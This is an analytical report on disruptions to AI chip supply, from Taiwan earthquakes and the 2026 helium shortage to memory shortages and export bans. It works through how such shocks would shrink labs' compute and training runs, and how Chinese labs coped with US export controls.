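Taiwan lies on active geological faults, and TSMC has repeatedly recovered from earthquakes. After the earthquake of April 2024, the island's strongest in 25 years, the company reported that over 70% of its machines were working again within ten hours. It later put the loss at about NT$3 billion, less than 0.5% of that quarter's revenue. But the epicentre was off the east coast and TSMC's fabs are in the west, so an earthquake closer to them could do more damage.

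A power failure can set a fab's production back by far longer than the outage lasts. An advanced wafer spends months in the fab, and an interruption at the wrong step can ruin it. If a fab finishes 100 wafers a day and has 9,000 in progress, a one-hour failure that spoils a tenth of them would destroy 900 wafers, or nine days of output. Some of the loss would reach buyers only months later, when the spoiled wafers were due to be finished.

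AI buyers have some protection if TSMC gives them priority over phone makers. Chiam and colleagues put AI's share of 3-nanometre output at just under 60% in 2026, so AI buyers could still have got all their chips if an earthquake had removed 20% of that output. They expect the share to reach 86% in 2027, when the same loss would leave AI buyers about 7% short even if everyone else got nothing.

No recent earthquake shows what a severe one close to one of TSMC's main sites would do. TSMC spreads its Taiwanese fabs across several cities, so one earthquake is unlikely to stop all of them. A loss of 10% to 30% of output for a few months seems a reasonable bad case, but this range is a judgement rather than an estimate from past disasters.

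### The Strait of Hormuz and helium

The war between Iran and the US and Israel disrupted the supply of helium, an important material for chipmakers. The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and normal shipping through it stopped when the war began on 28 February 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, missiles and drones hit Qatar's main gas complex the same day, and its operator halted production two days later. The world lost about 30% of its helium supply and 20% of its liquefied natural gas supply.

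Chipmakers use helium, a by-product of natural gas production, to cool wafers, and they have no affordable substitute. Taiwan looked especially vulnerable to a shortage because it bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). On 21 March, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) reported that shortages would start to be felt within weeks.

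In April 2026, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* predicted that chip production would probably continue, because chipmakers could afford to outbid other users of energy and helium. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, which would have cost about $3 billion at Taiwan's average industrial price, or roughly 3% of the company's revenue. TSMC's operating margin was above 50%, and Nvidia's gross margin was 70% to 75%.

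These figures show how much TSMC could pay. If electricity takes 3% of revenue and profit takes 50%, the power price can double at a cost of only 3 percentage points of margin. It would have to rise almost 18-fold to wipe out the whole operating profit:

1 + 50 ÷ 3 ≈ 17.7

Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. Epoch AI also cited an estimate that a year-long closure could push European gas to almost four times its pre-war price. If electricity prices had risen as much, TSMC's margin would have fallen from 50% to about 41%, a large drop but not a reason to close a fab. A government could still ration power regardless of what fabs offered to pay, though Epoch AI suspected that Taiwan and South Korea would protect chipmakers before other businesses.

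The argument about helium was similar. Chipmakers use about 24% of the world's helium supply. If a third of that supply disappears, the remaining 67% is still nearly three times what they need, so they can keep making chips as long as other users cut back. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) reached the same conclusion about the immediate threat two weeks later.

The prediction held up. In June, Petroni and Orru reported in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that helium spot prices had more than doubled but chip plants had kept running. By July, the US had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

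The strait was still closed to normal traffic in the autumn, and the helium shortage continued. TSMC's third-quarter revenue still rose to $46.7 billion, 16.2% more than in the second, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the record profit to demand for AI. Revenue is indirect evidence of output, since it can also rise with prices. But in November Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quoted a chemist, Sophia Hayes, who had heard of no company closing a plant. The worst case it found was Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, where one of three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries.

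High margins were only part of the reason chipmakers had enough helium in 2026. They also had long-term contracts and stocks on site, and Petroni and Orru cite a Moody's analyst who said underground caverns held more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. So 2026 doesn't show whether high margins alone would have been enough. A closure that outlasted the stored gas would be a harder test.

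Governments can also stop the highest bidder from buying. Chan (2026) reported in *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking* that China temporarily banned helium exports in July. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought the global effect might be small because China exports relatively little helium, though Wang counts the ban among the reasons supply routes for chipmaking materials changed. A similar ban by the US, which produces around a third of the world's helium, would leave Taiwan and South Korea with far fewer sellers.

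The energy shock was also milder than it looked from ship counts. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reports a near-total collapse in visible traffic, but many tankers crossed with their transponders off. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) cites an estimate that crude exports through the strait in early October were only about 40% below their pre-war level.

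Chipmakers can get through a helium shortage by outbidding other buyers, because they need only part of the remaining supply. Outbidding can't make up for the loss of Taiwan's packaging plants, because AI buyers already use most of those plants' output and would find very little for sale elsewhere.

### Memory shortages and the loss of a supplier

In 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, blamed the shortage of AI chips on packaging. After TSMC rapidly expanded its packaging, memory and 3-nanometre wafers became scarce instead. By June 2026 eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) described growing bottlenecks in memory and packaging.

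Increasing the supply of one input has a limited effect, as the example at the start of this section shows. There is enough logic for 10 million chips, memory for 8 million and packaging for 12 million. A 50% increase in memory would be enough for 12 million chips, but output would rise by only 25%, from 8 million to 10 million, because logic would become the limit.

In the 2026 memory shortage, AI buyers have competed with phone and computer makers for the same wafers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. If a factory that can make 100 units of ordinary memory moves 30% of its wafers to HBM, it loses 30 units of ordinary memory and gains only about 10 units of HBM. Phone and computer makers then have to bid against one another for the remaining 70 units.

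The shortage came mainly from rising demand, but it gives some idea of what would follow the sudden loss of a memory supplier. Suppose a fire or an attack stopped production at one of the three main HBM makers, and that maker held 40% of the market. AI chip output could fall by up to 40% about eight weeks later, once the packaging plants had used up their HBM stocks.

The other two companies could then convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, which would again shift much of the shortage to phone and computer makers. They would also need more equipment to stack the chips, and Nvidia would have to test the new supply, so a full recovery might take about a year, though this timing is also a judgement.

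### A government ban on sales or rental

A government can cut off one group of buyers within days without any factory stopping production. The chips then go to other buyers, as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) did after American export controls closed the Chinese market. A ban can therefore make chips easier to get for labs outside the target country.

A ban on rental can do more immediate damage than a ban on sales. A lab that owns 60 units of compute and rents another 40 abroad would stop growing if it could no longer buy chips, but it would still have 100 units. Losing access to rentals would immediately cut it to 60. The American rules of November 2026 that stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres threatened this kind of loss. Every other cause mainly cuts the flow of new chips and leaves labs with the compute they already have.

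Bans can last for years, as American controls on chip sales to China have since 2022, but governments can also loosen them quickly. The Trump administration relaxed some of the restrictions it inherited. Bans also reduce labs' access to chips by less than governments intend because of smuggling and foreign subsidiaries, as has happened with Chinese labs.

American labs face a different form of the same risk, since China can restrict the materials they depend on. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point to China's 2025 controls on rare-earth metals and magnets as a sign that it is increasingly willing to impose such restrictions.

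### Ranking the causes

Multiplying the depth of a supply cut by its duration gives the months of normal AI chip production lost. For example, a 20% cut that lasts ten months removes two months of production. The table shows this loss for a bad but plausible version of each event.

| Event | Largest cut in new AI chips | Duration | Production lost | Buyers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War that destroys Taiwan's fabs | Over 90% | Three years or more | Over 30 months | Everyone |
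| Three-month blockade, fabs idle | Over 90% | Almost seven months | About six months | Everyone, unless China is selective |
| Loss of a supplier with 40% of HBM | 40%, shrinking steadily | One year | Two to three months | Everyone, including phone and PC makers |
| Severe earthquake in Taiwan | 20% | Three months | Under one month | Everyone, phone makers first |
| Loss of a third of the world's helium | Close to zero | Over nine months so far | Close to zero | Mainly users outside chipmaking |
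| Ban on sales | Up to 100% for the target | Often years | Up to 12 months per year | Target country only |

Only the helium and ban rows describe events that have already happened. The war and blockade rows are based on facts about where the packaging plants are and how long fabs take to build, but the extent of the damage and the length of the blockade are guesses. The supply cuts and recovery times for memory and earthquakes are almost entirely judgement.

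A destructive war would cause the largest loss of production under nearly any reasonable assumptions. Even if the fabs survived and exports stopped for only a year, it would remove about 11 months of production, nearly twice as much as the blockade. The order of the memory and earthquake rows is much less certain. TSMC makes most of its 3-nanometre chips in Tainan, so an earthquake that closed that site for six months could easily remove more production than the loss of a memory supplier.

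## After a supply shock, how many large training runs are still possible?

If deliveries of new AI chips stopped, labs would keep the chips they already have but could not grow as planned. The number of large training runs still possible would depend mainly on how long the existing chips keep working and how much of their capacity a lab can spare for training.

### The compute stock with and without new chips

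Next year's compute stock is whatever remains of this year's, plus the new chips:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − share lost to failure and retirement) + new chips

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's stock of AI compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 100 units of compute would become 330 after one year and 1,089 after two. If no new chips arrived and none failed, the stock would stay at 100 units, which is 30% of the trend level after one year and 9% after two.

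The 3.3-fold average includes the boom of 2023, when quarterly additions of capacity were growing roughly sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Growth has since slowed, and in November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, by a group of AI forecasters, projected 2.25-fold growth a year up to the end of 2027. When capacity is growing more slowly, a halt in supply prevents less of it from being added.

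| Growth without a shock | Stock after one year's halt, as a share of trend | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 30% | 9% |
| 2.6-fold a year | 38% | 15% |
| 2.25-fold a year | 44% | 20% |

Most shocks would reduce the flow of chips rather than stop it. The next table starts with 100 units and assumes 2.6-fold growth without a shock. Each cut is a percentage of the chips that would otherwise have arrived.

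| Cut in new chips | Stock after one year | Share of trend | Stock after two years | Share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 100% | 676 | 100% |
| 20% | 228 | 88% | 561 | 83% |
| 50% | 180 | 69% | 388 | 57% |
| 100% | 100 | 38% | 100 | 15% |

Losing a large memory supplier might eliminate two to three months of production, which roughly matches the 20% row for one year. Even if half of all new chips failed to arrive, the stock would grow by 80% in the first year. It would stop growing only if supply halted almost completely, which a war over Taiwan could cause.

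The stock of working chips would also keep growing for a while after deliveries stopped, because some chips are always waiting to be installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. If deliveries had stopped then, the working stock would still have risen by 25% with one-quarter installation and 67% with two-quarter installation. The 25% increase is more likely, because the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later said the time had fallen to weeks by the end of that year. With that increase, the working stock a year after the last delivery would be 48% of trend instead of 38%.

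Counting H100-equivalents understates the damage to inference. Newer chips have improved more in memory and connections than in peak speed, and inference depends heavily on both. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which process long inputs, grew 4.6-fold in the year when peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A one-year halt would therefore leave capacity for agents at 22% of its trend level.

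### How long would the existing chips last?

Failure records include both permanent chip losses and faults that a restart or repair can fix. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to Tom's Hardware. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory another 72. At the combined rate of these two faults, about 9% of the chips would be affected each year. If every such fault destroyed a chip, about a quarter of the stock would be lost in three years without replacements.

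Many faults don't destroy the chip. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites failure rates at IBM of 2% to 5% a month, with many cases needing repair by the manufacturer. At those rates, a cluster without repairs would lose between a fifth and almost half of its hardware in a year.

A supply shock could make repairs harder, since replacement parts come from many of the same factories as new chips. If a quarter of the faults IBM saw became impossible to fix, the permanent loss would be 6% to 14% a year. The quarter is an assumption, and operators could fix more of the faults by taking working parts from broken servers.

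Labs also need spare chips to keep a large run going when some hardware fails. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American supercomputer with several generations of Nvidia GPUs. Cui projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more hardware than the work requires. Improving the availability of each GPU to 99.9% would reduce that extra hardware to a quarter of the projected amount. After a halt in supply, a lab without spares would have to take them from the chips it was already using.

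The evidence on how long chips can physically last is thin. Tom's Hardware reported an unnamed Google architect's claim that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that they last much longer, citing two supercomputers. Summit ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that its operators had to buy a second set. Titan ran from 2012 to 2019. These operating records are better evidence than an anonymous remark, but newer chips draw much more power than the V100 and may wear out sooner.

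In normal times, owners retire chips because better ones have come out. Brightman, an analyst cited by Fortune (2026), calculated that an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains why this happens in a data centre with limited power. Each new generation does more work per watt, so eventually the owner earns more by using an old chip's electricity to run a new one.

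A halt removes that reason to retire old chips, because no new ones are available to replace them. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,400 including its share of the site's other equipment. Electricity to run one for a year would cost roughly $1,000 to $2,500 at the prices Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4. The same chip would bring in up to $24,000 in rent at October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, so owners would have a strong reason to keep it running. Many already move older chips to less demanding inference work, and SiliconANGLE describes six years as the emerging standard for how long companies spread the cost of a GPU in their accounts.

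Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years. The exact lifespan hardly matters for a short halt, because most of the stock is new. The table assumes that sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year before the halt and that every chip stops working at the same age.

| Years without new chips | Stock lost if chips last three years | Stock lost if chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Under 1% |
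| 2 | 36% | 2% |
| 3 | 100% | 6% |

Real chips fail at many different ages, so the losses would be more gradual than in the middle column. But a halt of three years or more, which the destruction of Taiwan's fabs could cause, might shrink the stock as well as stop its growth. For a one-year halt, a loss of 2% to 10% seems a reasonable estimate.

### From chips to training runs

Suppose a lab has one million H100-equivalents, about what Epoch AI estimates Meta's AI lab used in December 2025. If each delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, in one year they perform:

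1,000,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP

A lab can use only part of this compute for final training runs. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim cited reports that labs devote something like 60% of their compute to R&D. If a fifth of that goes to final runs, they get 12% of the total, or about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is enough for fifteen runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, or three of 5 × 10²⁶, the size of Grok 4's. A single run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take 40% of the lab's yearly compute.

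All of these inputs are illustrative. OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 suggest that final runs took closer to 5% of its compute. At that share, a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or one of 5 × 10²⁶. The assumed speed comes from the earlier cost example and would be lower for reinforcement learning.

The largest labs now have several times as much compute. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple during the year, as it had in 2024 and 2025, to about 7 million H100-equivalents. With 12% of that, a lab could do 21 runs of Grok 4's size in a year. Such a lab could lose a full year of new chips and still have far more compute than it needs to repeat the largest run on public record.

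A halt does much more harm to a lab that needs its next run to be larger than its last. The table starts with Grok 4's run, and each later row adds a year of growth at the past rate, which Epoch AI estimates at about fivefold a year. The percentages are shares of all the computing a lab can do in a year if its stock of chips stays fixed.

| Size of run | Lab with 1 million H100-equivalents | Lab with 7 million |
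|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4% | 0.6% |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 20% | 3% |
| 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 99% | 14% |
| 6.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP | More than it has | 71% |

The larger lab could increase its run size fivefold twice without spending much more than 12% of its compute on the final run, but a third increase would force it to give up most of its other work. The smaller lab couldn't make even the second increase. Because final runs use a small part of a lab's compute, a fixed stock of chips would limit total R&D well before it limited the size of the largest run. Outsiders don't know the size of labs' unpublished runs, so labs might already be further down the table when a halt begins than public records suggest.

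The size of individual data centres also limits training runs, since training is simplest when all the chips are close together. The largest known site in mid-2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's list of key findings. Using the whole site, Anthropic would need about 207 days for a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI also found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. A halt in chip supply would leave some new sites partly empty, perhaps including SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which the company planned to expand to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Labs could then link several sites or move chips between them, though this would slow training or lose working time.

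### How a lab could free compute for a large run

The lab with a million H100-equivalents uses 12% of its compute for final runs, 48% for experiments and other R&D, and 40% for inference. To complete the run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, it has to devote another 28% of its total compute to final runs.

The lab could get all of that compute from R&D by cutting experiments from 48% to 20%. This would be the quickest solution, and customers wouldn't notice at first. But researchers use experiments to learn which methods work, so the lab would make its most expensive run with less evidence than usual that it would succeed. If a $2 billion programme breaks even at a 56% chance of success, and experiments had raised its chance from 50% to 70%, cutting them would turn an expected profit into an expected loss.

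The alternative is to serve fewer customers. Taking all 28% from inference would mean refusing 70% of the lab's inference work. Labs have already cut back on a smaller scale. In March 2026, some of Anthropic's heaviest users reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes, Scientific American reports. The company made subscribers use up their limits faster at busy times and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate plans. It had also lowered its coding tool's default thinking setting. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while demand for its coding assistant was surging.

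A shock would make such choices much harder, because demand would probably keep growing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year and the capacity to serve them about 3.4-fold. The levels of both are very uncertain. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a large open model, depending mainly on the length of the requests. Estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to capacity would roughly triple each year. With no new chips, the ratio would grow almost tenfold a year, except for any gains from better software.

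A lab can get some extra compute from its inference chips when demand is low. Heim points out that inference peaks when people are awake, while training runs around the clock. If half of the lab's inference chips were idle for eight hours a day, it could use them for experiments and gain compute equal to about 7% of its total. It probably couldn't use them for the final run, which needs the same chips to work together without long breaks.

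Training a smaller model saves more compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token of training text. Serving takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter the model uses and each token it processes. If the lab halves the number of parameters and doubles the training text, the run uses the same compute, but serving the model takes about half as much arithmetic. That could free up to 20% of the lab's compute. The saving is smaller for long requests, where much of the arithmetic goes into keeping track of earlier text. The smaller model may also be somewhat less capable than a larger one trained with the same compute. Epoch AI expects many everyday users to move to smaller models if compute becomes scarce, and expects those models to match today's best ones quickly as methods improve.

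The lab could also spread the run over a longer period. If the lab gave the run 20% of its chips, training would take almost two years, and the methods chosen at the start might be badly out of date by then.

Finally, the lab could skip the large pre-training run and put more reinforcement learning into a model it already has. Much of reinforcement learning consists of a model attempting tasks separately, so a lab could do that part on scattered or older chips that are poorly suited to pre-training. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Time horizons, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, grew 40% faster from October 2024. Both changes came roughly when labs began to emphasise reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but labs' compute was also growing quickly, so the timing doesn't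 prove that reinforcement learning caused them.

A lab would most likely combine several of these. It might free up 15% of its compute from a smaller model, 8% from experiments and 5% from customers, which would allow the large run without a drastic cut anywhere. It could do this once, but a run five times larger still would need about twice as much compute as its chips can provide in a year.

### How much could labs get from other users?

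Labs could make up for some of the missing chips by outbidding other users, but how many depends on how much of the world's compute they already have. The table shows the compute estimates Epoch AI published in September 2026 for the five leading American developers, with each lab's share of a working stock of 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
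|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The total is about 38%. If installation takes two quarters rather than one, the working stock was 12 million, and the five labs already used just over half of it.

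With 38% of the world's AI compute, the five labs could have increased their compute at most 2.6-fold, and only by taking every other AI chip in the world. The world's stock had recently been growing by that factor each year. OpenAI's compute had been growing fourfold a year, so that increase would have replaced only about eight months of its usual growth.

The labs could never get all the compute they don't already use. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and other companies have paid for much of that. By outside estimates, Meta was using about half of its compute in mid-2025 to choose the posts and ads people see, which is how it makes most of its money. Neither company would readily give up those chips. If the labs obtained a quarter of the compute they didn't already use, they would have about 40% more than before. That would be a large gain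 in a year without new chips, but at its past rate, OpenAI's compute would grow that much in about three months.

Deals between the five leading labs don't add to their total compute. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX in 2026, it gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of what it had used the previous December, but those chips came from another of the five labs.

The reserve is also shrinking. If OpenAI and Anthropic both quadrupled their compute in 2026 while the other three labs kept their share, the five ended the year with about 48% of the world total. They could then have roughly doubled their compute by taking all the rest. In an example from Epoch AI, the two largest users start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total each year, and reach about 80% within five years. A shock in 2027 would therefore leave the leading labs with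 more chips of their own than a shock in 2025 would have, but with fewer to buy from others.

### Is the run still worth making?

A shock would raise the price of compute, so a lab that can find the chips for a run may still decide that the run is no longer worth the cost. Chip rental prices rose for much of 2026 even though the stock of chips was growing quickly. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% from October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) shows that by late November, prices for Nvidia's two main Blackwell chips were moving in opposite directions. It seems plausible that a complete halt in chip supply would double compute prices, but no such halt has happened.

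The $2 billion programme from the earlier example has a 70% chance of producing a model that earns $6 billion, of which $2.4 billion pays for inference. Suppose, for simplicity, that compute is the programme's only cost. If compute prices double, the programme costs $4 billion and inference costs $4.8 billion.

| Case | Contribution if the model succeeds | Expected contribution | Cost of programme | Expected gain or loss |
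|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | $3.6 billion | $2.52 billion | $2 billion | +$0.52 billion |
| Compute doubles, the lab keeps its old prices | $1.2 billion | $0.84 billion | $4 billion | −$3.16 billion |
| Compute and the lab's prices both double, sales volume holds | $7.2 billion | $5.04 billion | $4 billion | +$1.04 billion |
| Both double, sales volume halves | $3.6 billion | $2.52 billion | $4 billion | −$1.48 billion |

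At its old prices, the lab should cancel the programme. If it can double its prices and still sell as many tokens, the programme is worth twice as much as before, because every amount in the calculation has doubled. The programme is still worth running if the lab raises prices by at least 75% without losing volume, or if it doubles them and loses at most 21% of its volume.

Customers would probably accept large price increases if no one could offer them more compute. With a fixed number of chips and growing demand, prices would tend to rise until customers wanted only as many tokens as the chips could produce. The industry's total sales volume would then stay near its pre-shock level. But an individual lab could easily lose more than a fifth of its sales if a competitor with cheaper chips kept its prices low or had a better model.

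Labs may also be reluctant to raise prices. Heim said during the 2026 shortage that they preferred usage limits to higher prices, though he expected prices to rise eventually. A lab that limits usage but charges the same is in the second row of the table. It can sustain this for a few months, especially if it pays rents it agreed to before the shock. But it would earn too little to justify its next large run at the new cost of compute.

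### Who gains and who drops out?

Owners of existing chips would gain the most. The five technology companies that hold most of the world's AI compute could charge more for it or keep more for themselves. Smaller cloud companies would gain too, unless they had already committed to sell their capacity at the old rates. Even the fourth-year H100 that Brightman expected to lose $4,400 would probably become profitable. If its rent doubled from $2.74 an hour, it would bring in up to $24,000 more a year.

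Labs with firm contracts for working chips share in this gain. Suppose the lab in the example had agreed before the shock to pay $4.4 billion for all the compute it needs for training and inference. That compute would now be worth $8.8 billion, so the lab could make a $4.4 billion profit by renting it all to others, if its contract allowed. If it ran the programme and doubled its prices, it could expect a profit of about $5.4 billion, renting out the inference chips if the model failed. Only $1 billion of that comes from training, and the other $4.4 billion comes from having signed the contract before prices rose.

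The contract could also make a bad decision look profitable. If the lab ran the programme and kept its old prices, it would still expect an accounting profit of about $1.2 billion, but it would be $3.2 billion worse off than if it had rented out the chips.

Companies that rent chips by the hour or must soon renew their contracts would drop out first. At October's price of $2.74 per H100-hour, a start-up with $200 million could just afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the price doubled, that run would cost about $380 million, and the start-up could afford one only about half the size. Many smaller developers would probably stop pre-training and build on others' open models. Companies that serve those models would also struggle, because their customers chose them largely for their low prices.

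A contract offers much less protection if the supplier hasn't yet received the chips it covers. Anthropic signed deals for 14.8 gigawatts of capacity in the year to September 2026, but outside forecasters expected it to have only 5 to 6 gigawatts running by the end of December. If chip deliveries had stopped then, Anthropic would have had cheap access to the capacity already running, while most of what it had reserved for later years would have been buildings without chips.

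## What happened to Chinese labs when they lost access to the best chips?

Deliveries of AI chips have never stopped worldwide. The closest case is that of Chinese labs, which have mostly been unable to buy Nvidia's best chips legally since October 2022. Their models have stayed within months of the American frontier. This is only weak evidence that losing access to chips does little harm, because these labs kept getting chips in other ways and could learn from American competitors that had plenty.

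### What the United States barred, and when

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules, which it says are meant to control the items China needs to develop technologies, such as AI, for military use. The first rules applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia could no longer sell China its A100 or H100, so it designed the A800 and H800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. When BIS barred those too, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's peak speed but more memory.

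| Date | American rule | Result for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for the A100 and H100 | They could still buy the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Licence needed for the A800 and H800 | They could buy the H20 from 2024 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Legal sales stopped at once |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Sales became legal again, but Chinese officials discouraged them |
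| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | They needed both governments' approval |
| November 2026 | Licence needed for large overseas data centres with Chinese customers | They may lose compute they rent abroad |

The H20 ban of April 2025 was the most sudden of these steps. It left Nvidia with a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer sell, but lasted only about three months. Part of the shortage was the Chinese government's choice, because China also restricted its own labs' chip imports. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the start-up Moonshot AI as getting around both Chinese import controls and American export controls.

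The rule of 16 November 2026 concerned rented compute. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), suppliers now need a licence for any data centre, in any country, that serves companies headquartered in China and exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 130 days to repeat the training run of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released in December 2024. A much larger run would need a licence or several separate sites.

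Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports. The same rule formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan to control exports of chips and model weights to most of the world. Companies would have had to comply with the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, but the government never enforced it.

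The new rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect immediately, while Stan reports that it would take effect when published in the Federal Register. Even if it took effect immediately, Chinese tenants could keep their chips until mid-February 2027, so the rule does not explain anything about the models they released in 2026.

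### How the labs kept getting Nvidia chips

Some Chinese companies already had chips when the controls began. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the lab DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 A100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. The training took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. Chinese buyers also stocked up on high-bandwidth memory just before American controls cut off sales to them.

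A lab can keep operating on stockpiled chips, but it can't grow. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

Chinese labs gained access to newer chips by renting them abroad. Until November 2026, American controls covered shipping chips but generally not using them over the internet. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres. A White House official claimed that Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips, GB300s in Thailand, to build Kimi K3, its flagship model of July 2026 (Stan 2026, *White House*). According to Ferreira, the US government says Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's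 chief executive, disputed the White House account.

Other chips reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the only direct evidence comes from court cases, traders and occasional seizures.

It can be hard to tell rental from smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, and American officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Whether the chips are in Malaysia or China matters little for a lab's training plans, but it matters a great deal for estimates of Chinese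 compute, because counts of chips inside China leave out those abroad.

### Training on Huawei chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. In April 2025, Huawei reported using 8,192 of them to train its own 135-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra, on 13.2 trillion tokens of text. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. Ascend chips can therefore train a large model, at least when Huawei's own engineers run the training.

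According to the Financial Times in August 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train its next reasoning model on Huawei's Ascend chips. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only for inference. The model missed its planned launch in May. The newspaper cited unnamed people rather than DeepSeek, but this is the clearest reported case of a delay that followed from the shortage of Nvidia chips.

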